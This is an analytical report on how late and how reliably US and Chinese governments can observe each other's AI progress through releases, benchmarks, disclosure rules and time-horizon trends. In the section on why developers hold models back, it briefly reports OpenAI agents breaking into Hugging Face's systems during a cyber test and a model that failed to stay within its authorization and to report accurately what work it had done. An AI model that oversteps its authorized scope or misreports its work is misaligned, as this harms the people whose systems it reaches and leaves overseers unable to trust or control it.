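# How Late and How Reliably Rival National AI Programs Can Be Observed

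## What is a signpost, and why does it matter when it becomes visible?

The United States and China each treat progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national power, and each monitors the other's progress. Much of the evidence is public. Companies release models, researchers publish test scores, customs offices count chips, and commercial satellites photograph data centers under construction. Intelligence services collect the rest. Governments, and the analysts who advise them, base plans on what they expect to see. A government might leave its export rules alone as long as the rival stays a year behind, and tighten them if the gap closes. It might wait for some sign of a breakthrough before starting an emergency program, offering to negotiate, or (in the most aggressive proposals) sabotaging the rival's project. Such a plan works only if the sign appears early enough to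 act on and means what the planner thinks it means.

### Assumptions, signposts and triggers

A signpost is an observable event or quantity that a planner watches to learn whether an assumption still holds. The term comes from military planning. Around 1990 the US Army wanted plans that reached up to 30 years ahead, just as the Soviet Union was collapsing and extrapolated trends were becoming less useful. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for this purpose. Planners first list the plan's assumptions, which are assertions about the future whose failure would force a significant change of plan. They then identify which assumptions could fail within the planning period and choose signposts for each of those. RAND defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing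 vulnerability of an assumption".

One of their illustrations comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment assumed high gas prices, which depended in part on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the market. Shell's planners worked out who would lead an opening to the West if one came, without trying to forecast Soviet politics. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985, anyone with that list could see the signpost.

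A signpost starts a planned change of policy only when it reaches a set value, called a trigger. Haasnoot (2012) traces this idea to work by Walker and colleagues in 2001. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) builds signposts and triggers into a method for water management in the Rhine delta. Planners prepare several alternative actions and estimate a "sell-by date" for each, the time after which it no longer meets the goals. They carry out the urgent actions, start monitoring, and hold the others until a trigger occurs. For the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the fresh water of the Netherlands, Haasnoot and colleagues judged that current policy would probably suffice for about 30 years and that improvements would add roughly 10 more.

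Planners who apply this method to AI can't settle for dates as rough as those Haasnoot and colleagues used in the Dutch case, such as a tipping point 50 years off, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60. They also have to account for rivals who may disguise their programs, a problem the Dutch didn't face with sea-level rise.

### From a development to a policy in force

Five steps separate a development in a rival's laboratory from a changed policy. The development leaves a trace, perhaps a test score or a power contract. Someone collects the trace, and someone interprets it by deciding what it shows and how sure to be. A decision-maker then chooses a response, and the response takes effect. The observation lag is the time from the development until the decision-maker has a usable report of it, which covers the first three steps. The response time runs from that report until the chosen policy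 takes effect.

A case from 2026 shows how long the observation lag can be. In mid-July Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had models that may already have passed an early warning threshold the company had set for automated AI research. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Counting from 15 July, four weeks passed before collection began, collection and interpretation took eleven more, and publication took another, for a total of 113 days. The lag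 was longer if the models crossed the threshold before that date. A narrower inquiry might have been faster, because METR was also answering larger questions at the time. But Anthropic had invited METR and given it access to unpublished scores and to staff, and an observer in a rival government starts without an invitation or that access.

Response time gets less attention and can easily be the longer of the two. Dewar and colleagues mention that in the Army's planning system at the time, a new action could affect plans no sooner than two years out, because planning did not touch the budget for earlier years. An export rule can take effect in less than two years, but a power plant cannot be built that quickly.

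They derive a rule about waiting from these delays. The planner can wait if a sign will give warning early enough for the response to work. If the warning will come too late, the planner should consider acting now. If no warning is likely, waiting is safe only if the response works quickly once the assumption has plainly failed. A planner can offset some of the delay by setting the trigger at a value that will be reached earlier, though finding the right value takes some calculation.

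Leading indicators, such as data-center construction, are useful because they appear before the capability they point to. A lagging indicator, such as a public release, appears after the capability exists. Dewar and colleagues describe a workshop on a future in which rivals had neutralized America's long-range weapons. Demonstrations of the enabling technology were a leading indicator of that future. Planners knew roughly how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a weapon in the field, so they could also use the demonstrations to estimate when the capability would arrive. The participants also listed a very late indicator, a war in which the American weapons turned out not to work.

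Leading indicators tend to give earlier but less certain warning. A half-built data hall may end up being used to train the rival's best model or to serve ordinary cloud customers, whereas anyone with access to a released model can test it.

### Misses, false alarms and the weight of a sign

Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be both unambiguous and genuine, and they expect it to be harder to make one unambiguous. Their example is the assumption that the United States would remain the world's policeman. If the United Nations steps into one conflict instead, the assumption looks weaker, but they argue that it would not be refuted even if the United Nations stepped into the next seven. Someone has to judge how much each instance counts, and simple arithmetic makes that judgment explicit.

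Suppose an intelligence office follows 200 foreign AI projects for a year, and 10 of them reach a level of capability that would justify a change of policy. The office reports 8 of the 10 in time. The other 2 are misses, whether the office reports them late or never. The office also wrongly reports that 19 of the 190 projects that stay below that level have reached it, and these reports are false alarms.

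If only 10 of 200 cases are real, an office that catches 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly reports 10 percent of the others will issue 27 reports, of which 8 are true. Because real cases are so rare, a minister who acts on one of these reports has only about a 30 percent chance of being right.

The likelihood ratio isolates what the report itself contributes. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, here 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. Before any report, the odds that a given project has reached the level are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the report:

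(1/19) × 8 = 8/19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30 percent.

A second sign with a ratio of 8 raises the odds to 64 to 19, a probability of about 77 percent, if its errors are independent of the first sign's. If the second sign comes from the same source as the first (two newspapers quoting one leaked slide, say), its ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

The office does not report 20 percent of the projects that reached the level and 90 percent of those that did not, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. If the office watched a project and did not report it, the chance that the project reached the level falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, but this inference depends entirely on why the office was silent.

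### Why a development stays out of sight

Often the developer has published nothing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. METR did visit Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers at least know that a gap exists and roughly what it contains. Disclosure rules could narrow such gaps. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the law should require companies to report signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

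In other cases the evidence is public, but nobody has examined it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that many forecasters use, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 in mid-2026 as recent models without a result. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it warns that limited capacity makes it skip some releases. This kind of gap is the cheapest to close, because more staff and money would be enough. Until then, a missing result has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is equally likely whether or not the model is extraordinary.

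If a deliberately hidden project would leave the same public record as no project at all, analysts cannot tell from that record whether the project exists, no matter how many of them read it. They need a source that the other side does not control. Deception can also produce false alarms. Dewar and colleagues include a bank robber with an unloaded gun in their list of misleading signs, and a government that wants to look stronger than it is can bluff in the same way.

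### How much changes in a few months

A lag of half a year hardly matters to someone managing a lake, but how much it matters in AI depends on how fast AI is progressing. METR measures that progress by the task horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so METR pays specialists to carry out software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

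METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum commentary on the revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage of a further METR update on 20 November, gives a doubling time of four months.

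With a doubling time of *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(*t*/*d*). Suppose a rival's best model has a horizon of two hours, the observation lag is six months and the response takes six more. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon has grown to 3.6 hours when the report arrives and 6.6 hours when the policy takes effect. At a four-month doubling time, it has grown to 5.7 hours and then 16. Over the Army's two-year budget delay, the horizon would grow about elevenfold at a seven-month doubling time and 64-fold at a four-month one.

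Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, finds a steadier rise. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At these rates, the index rises seven or eight points in six months.

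Analysts know how fast the task horizon is growing better than they know its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a planner who acts when the horizon reaches a fixed length, an error that large would shift the trigger by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at the four-month doubling rate. Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,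 though both are tenfold increases. METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

A more basic objection is that the tasks are too tidy. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle, and that at 80 percent success the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. OpenAI's own figures support his claim about task length. In October its agents finished only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which puts their horizon far below 16 hours. The figures give less support to his claim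 about slow growth. The agents finished 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At that modest success rate, the horizon at least doubled in seven months, unless staff changed the kind of work they handed over, which OpenAI says may have happened.

Public data may also understate the current pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement,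 AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with no other change in speed, but thinks the internal models rule this out. METR is more cautious. It allows a range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up and notes that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually low. Still, an outside observer who extrapolates from released models risks both starting from an outdated level and underestimating the rate of progress.

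Five kinds of public sign are available to an observer of either country:

| Public indicator | What it measures | Leads or lags the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | What a developer lets others use | Lags |
| Benchmark results | A model's scores on a fixed set of tasks | Lags |
| Chip imports and production | Computing capacity a country can acquire | Leads |
| Satellite images of data centers | Construction and equipment at large computing sites | Leads |
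| Researchers' moves and publications | Where skilled people work, and which results they make public | Moves lead; publications mostly lag |

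## How far do public model releases trail what a developer already has?

Public releases trail what a developer already has, and the developer decides by how long. In the 2026 cases with usable dates, developers had a model for between one and three and a half months before outsiders got it or one of the same class. Most of these figures are lower bounds, because developers seldom publish the date a model first worked.

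### From training to general release

Outsiders can't reliably measure the delay between the end of training and a model's release, because training has no clear end. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training, and they can use an early snapshot while training continues. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an extreme case. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August and started using the unfinished model on famous open problems in mathematics on 1 September. Four days later, roughly 10,000 agents running on the model produced what OpenAI presents as a solution to one of them, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The model was still training when OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

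The next stage is internal use, and some developers now test a model before letting their own staff use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour review before an early version went to staff on 24 February. OpenAI introduced a similar check for GPT-6 Astra, its main model of autumn 2026. Outsiders have no official information at this stage, but employees know about the model and may talk about it.

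Such talk spreads quickly but becomes less accurate as it does. OpenAI began its mathematics effort because its researchers had heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The rumor was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. A well-connected competitor had heard within days, perhaps hours, that something had happened, but it misjudged what it was and committed thousands of agents on that basis.

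Outside testers get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organizations, and METR evaluated it in March. Fortune (2026) reported that the early testers of GPT-6 Astra included the US government and some companies that OpenAI declined to name. So the US government can test an American model while the Chinese government is still waiting for its release.

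On 7 April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It also published a system card of more than 200 pages, its first for a model it had not made commercially available. A foreign government could read Anthropic's scores for the model but could not reproduce them without access to a partner.

Even a publicly released model may show less capability than its developer has. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, says that the public Claude Fable 5.2 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organizations. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3 and 89.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 on two cybersecurity benchmarks, and no score for Fable 5.2 on either. A foreign analyst who tests the public version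 for hacking ability therefore mostly measures the safeguards rather than the underlying model's ability.

### How long the gaps were

The table counts from the earliest date on which the developer demonstrably had the model. All dates are from 2026.

| Model | Developer had it by | Developer disclosed it | Outsiders could use it | Gap before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | 7 April, selected partners only | At least 42 days |
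| Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class | 24 February (Mythos Preview) | 7 April (Mythos Preview) | 9 June | At least 105 days, across two different models |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August | 1 August | 3 September, a few organizations first | At least 33 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Late September | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least seven weeks, to the successor |
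| OpenAI's mathematics model | 5 September | 8 September | Not by 17 November, unless GPT-6.2 Astra descends from it | At least 73 days |

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are two configurations of a new model, according to their system card (Anthropic, 2026), so the public never received Mythos Preview itself. The 105 days in the Fable 5 row measure how long ordinary users waited for a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. If task horizons double every four months, they grow 1.8-fold in that time.

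GPT-6 Astra's starting date comes from *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an announcement in which OpenAI credited ten results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) linked to it on 1 August. The model must have existed earlier, since it had already solved the problems. An analyst who missed that announcement and counted from OpenAI's security notice of 7 August would get 27 days instead of 33. The end date is also a little uncertain, because in *GPT-6 Astra* OpenAI promised access to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and to paying users "over the coming days".

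When the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began, OpenAI already had a better model. The company describes its mathematics model as "significantly more capable" than Astra, and its agents were already working on the fluid equations. A rival who obtained Astra on its first day and tested it perfectly would still have underestimated OpenAI. Each release ends the delay for that model, but the best public model may always trail the best internal one.

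The gap is hardest to estimate for the mathematics model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 28 August the company restarted a large reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) that it had paused, and that the runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. The mathematics model had been in training since the same day, so it may well have come from that run. If so, an early form of it existed before 28 August, and it could be an ancestor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as OpenAI's new frontier model. But the shared date is weak evidence. If the two models are unrelated, public releases still trailed the mathematics model in mid-November.

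### Results from models that nobody else can use

A developer can show what an unreleased model does without giving anyone access. OpenAI published its fluid-equation proof three days after the agents found it, when nobody outside the company could use the model. It included a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a mathematician in Beijing can examine the result without having to trust OpenAI. Few voluntary disclosures would reach a foreign observer sooner or be harder to fake.

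Published results give only a partial picture of a model, because the developer chooses which ones to show. The ten results credited to Astra cost roughly $2,000 each at an earlier model's prices, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest a more reliable model than ten in a thousand. The February exercise in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) was more informative because OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of a challenge that outside mathematicians had written, which fixed the number of attempts in advance. However, judging the answers took expert review, because the problems called for long arguments in specialized fields.

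The fluid-equation proof took about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). It shows what the model can do when its owner spends very heavily, but a rival would learn less from it about what the model does in everyday research.

### Why developers hold models back

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for such decisions, did not require it to withhold the model, so a foreign analyst could not have predicted the decision from the policy.

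OpenAI delayed Astra for a similar reason, but also for others. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that incident and Astra's early test results as two separate reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Astra played no part in the break-in, but OpenAI still paused some of its training for two weeks while it hardened its systems. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release slipped first because of the pause and then because of extra safety work. Outsiders could not tell how many of the 33 days were due to the pause, how many were due to the safety work, or how many OpenAI would have needed anyway to prepare a launch.

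Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. The model was held back because of these safety-relevant shortcomings, whereas Mythos Preview was held back because it was so capable. These reasons should push a rival's estimate of what the developer already has in different directions, but from outside both cases look like a launch that did not happen.

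Governments can also restrict access to a model. According to Anthropic's Mythos page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organizations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval. Withdrawing a model from the market does not make it less capable. OpenAI's contact with the administration over Astra was looser, at least by the official account. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said the company had volunteered its plans to delay.

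A launch that looks like a hurried response to competitors can mislead observers about when the model was ready. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, soon after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over its competitive position. According to Fortune (2025), business customers such as Notion, Shopify and Zoom had already been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it was finished before the declaration. An observer who assumed the work began with the code red would have concluded that OpenAI built a frontier model in days.

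A shortage of chips could have the same effect, since a developer needs chips to serve a model to customers as well as to train the next one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, reports that top Chinese labs name scarce computing power as a chief constraint. A Chinese lab might therefore finish a strong model but lack the chips to offer it widely. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed the delays above to safety, although Anthropic used the word "largely" in its account of Mythos Preview, so there may have been other reasons.

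A late release is thus about as likely if the rival has a dangerously strong model as if it has a disappointing one, so observers can infer little from the delay about which it has. The developer's explanation adds some information, but a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's strength. Bloomberg noted that when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut. Technical detail helps to distinguish a warning from an advertisement. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model found two previously unknown flaws during a test and that it is disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws are real.

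### Open weights and closed access

For a foreign observer, an open-weight release is much better evidence than a closed one. American analysts can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own machines for as long as they like. They can also strip out its safeguards to see what it could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. Its developer cannot watch the tests or quietly replace the model halfway through. Analysts can also determine the model's size from the weights, which helps them estimate what it costs to run.

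Analysts must query a closed model through the developer's servers, and the developer can record their questions, refuse them, or cut off the account. Because the leading American developers keep their best models closed, this signpost has been harder for Chinese analysts to use than for American analysts, who have benefited from open Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts the spread of those open models among US intelligence's few advantages, because Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

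Open weights still show only what the developer chose to release, and they don't reliably show when the model was finished. Official release dates can also make the delay look longer than it was. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a preview of its V4 Pro model in April 2026 and officially released it on 13 August. An observer who waited for the official version would have seen the model about four months later than necessary.

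The American advantage depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish. In a May 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that they "seem to be moving away from open source" and keeping their best models proprietary. Anthropic competes with these labs and argues in the essay for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so the claim needs confirmation from someone with less at stake. Anthropic also complains there that Chinese labs often release the weights of models with dangerous uses. Both statements can be true if a lab publishes its second-best model and keeps the best private. The Chinese state could also encourage labs to publish less without announcing a rule, because leading firms have close ties to the government and, as AI Frontiers notes, must assist it on request.

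A shift of this kind would most weaken what analysts can infer when a lab releases nothing. Suppose a Chinese lab that has reached a given capability level has an 80 percent chance of releasing a model at that level within three months. If U.S. analysts initially see a 50 percent chance that the lab has reached that level, three months without a release lowers that chance to 17 percent (0.2 divided by 1.2). If the lab instead releases only 20 percent of such models within three months, the chance falls only to 44 percent (0.8 divided by 1.8), but analysts who don't notice the change will still estimate 17 percent.

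### DeepSeek and the delay in reading public evidence

DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, shocked financial markets and the technology industry in January 2025. It had cost far less to develop than comparable American models. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to The Cipher Brief, an intelligence newsletter quoted by AI Frontiers. The newsletter inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them of DeepSeek's accomplishment.

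DeepSeek published its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, about a month before the reaction to R1. The report explained how the company had trained a strong model cheaply. Satellites and spies could not have shortened that month, because the information was already public. The observation lag came from the time it took for someone to read the report, believe it, and explain to a senior official why it mattered.

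R1 added step-by-step reasoning to V3, so part of the surprise was a response to real news. The policymakers' surprise is also weak evidence of what the analysts knew. Some analysts may have understood V3 in December and written a memo that nobody read, in which case the memo would not have shortened the observation lag.

### What disclosure rules would change

In the United States, AI developers can choose whether to disclose most of what an outsider would want to know about their internal models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list what the public would need to know to follow the automation of AI research, including how far each company has got, and find that companies are not required to disclose the vast majority of it.

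Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would cover internal models directly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, stating whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal-only models, including any that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report dangers.

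The delay that the periodic summaries would remove depends on their frequency. If a model goes into internal use on a random day, it would appear in a quarterly report after 45 days on average and 90 at most. Monthly reports would cut the average to 15 days. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview 42 days after first internal use, without any such law. A duty to notify the government within 72 hours of first internal use would have cut that to 3 days, but the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule applies to incidents, so a model that works as intended would not trigger it.

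Voluntary disclosure has occasionally been even faster. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the morning after it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level in its safety framework for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI was not obliged to publish so quickly, and a planner can't count on the next developer doing the same.

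The confidential reports would go to Washington and help the American government understand its own companies. Beijing would learn about those companies no sooner, unless the reports leaked. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about the general science and about their progress in automating research, but they oppose legally requiring this and would limit public mandates to risk management. Their plan would also place government staff inside the companies, which again would help the American government first.

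US law cannot make Chinese labs report to the US government, so Fist and colleagues recommend that US agencies devote resources to spying on Chinese lab executives, lead researchers, regulators and computer systems.

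## What do benchmark results show about the gap between countries?

Public test results from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Evaluators' estimates vary within that range because they use different tests and different rules for converting scores into months. All of them compare released models, so their estimates need correcting to describe the models each country's laboratories have, including unreleased ones.

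Some policy proposals use this number to limit how much a country can slow its AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, examines this claim at length. If Washington planned a pause on that basis, a three-month error in the estimated gap would put its estimate of a safe pause off by three months. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

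### From points to months

Dividing a score gap by the rate at which the best score rises gives the time gap. The best score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by roughly 14 to 15 points a year, so a model 5 points behind is about four months behind. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in that rate to April 2024. Before then, a 5-point gap meant a lag of about eight months.

Developers release models in jumps, which makes the time gap between countries harder to measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can date the follower's model by the frontier model that scores just below it, which overstates the gap, or by the one that scores just above it, which understates the gap. The third option is to fit smooth lines through both sides' models and compare the lines.

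The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points. That score is between those of GPT-5 (150.0), released more than eight months earlier in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier in November 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro, an American model already on sale, scored 6 points more than Kimi K2.6. At 14 points a year, that is also a lag of about five months.

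A gap in months is also a backward-looking measure of the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) warns against reading it as the distance to the frontier. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 14 points a year. It passed the follower's current level about seven months ago. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost ten months to reach the leader's current level.

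80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind America's across dozens of tests. It also makes the common forecast that China will match today's most powerful American AI in about six months. The measured gap supports this forecast only if Chinese models keep improving as fast as American ones.

### What evaluators found in 2026

Epoch's most quoted figure is that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times, recomputed the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

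That rule makes the lag look shorter. Epoch says the lag would grow to six months if the open model's own estimate had to be strictly higher. It also reports an average gap of 8 points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Four, six and nearly seven months are therefore all valid readings of the same data.

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of success is

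*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this formula, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

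The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then a little over four months old. yaroslavvb used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, to match GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and estimated a gap of 3.4 months. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. Estimates of the gap for this one model range from two months or less to six months.

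Two further estimates cover cyber tasks alone. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on specific cyber tasks and simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber version of its index. These results are close enough that the two evaluators may not disagree.

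| Evaluator | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models and best closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | After mid-June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
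| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

Averages can hide the results that matter most to a planner. In July the two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their assessment doesn't estimate the gap in months, and its overall cyber score for the model has a wide margin of error because it rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. On that benchmark, in which a model must turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder.

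Kimi K3 attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If a government plans to act once a Chinese model can break into a small, weakly defended network unaided, that one success is more relevant than the average.

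### Open and closed are not China and America

Epoch's four-month figure is the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Its data include a closed Chinese model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its own servers, and two open American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. The figure approximates the gap between the two countries in 2026 only because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

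In other years the two comparisons gave quite different answers. In the summer of 2023, Meta's open Llama 2-70B scored 113 on Epoch AI's index and the Chinese Baichuan-7B scored 90, so the open models nearest the frontier were not Chinese. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It also compared countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

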